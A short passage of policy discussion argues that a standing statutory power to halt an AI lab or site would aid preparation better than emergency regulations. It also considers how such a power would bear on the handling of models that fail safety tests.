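A standing power would mainly improve preparation. Ministers cannot use emergency regulations to make a landlord install equipment or hold drills years in advance, because there is no emergency yet. With a standing power, the operator would know who could order a halt and how to check that the order was genuine. Officials would not have to draft a law overnight, and the halt could last until the site was safe. Investors could also read the conditions before they built anything.

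A shutdown power with a high threshold might make emergency regulations slightly harder to use. At present ministers can easily show that existing law might not be effective enough. If Parliament had passed such a power, a lab's lawyers would ask why ministers were using emergency regulations to get round it. Anyone drafting a shutdown power would therefore need to decide what should happen to a model that has failed a safety test but has not yet harmed anyone.
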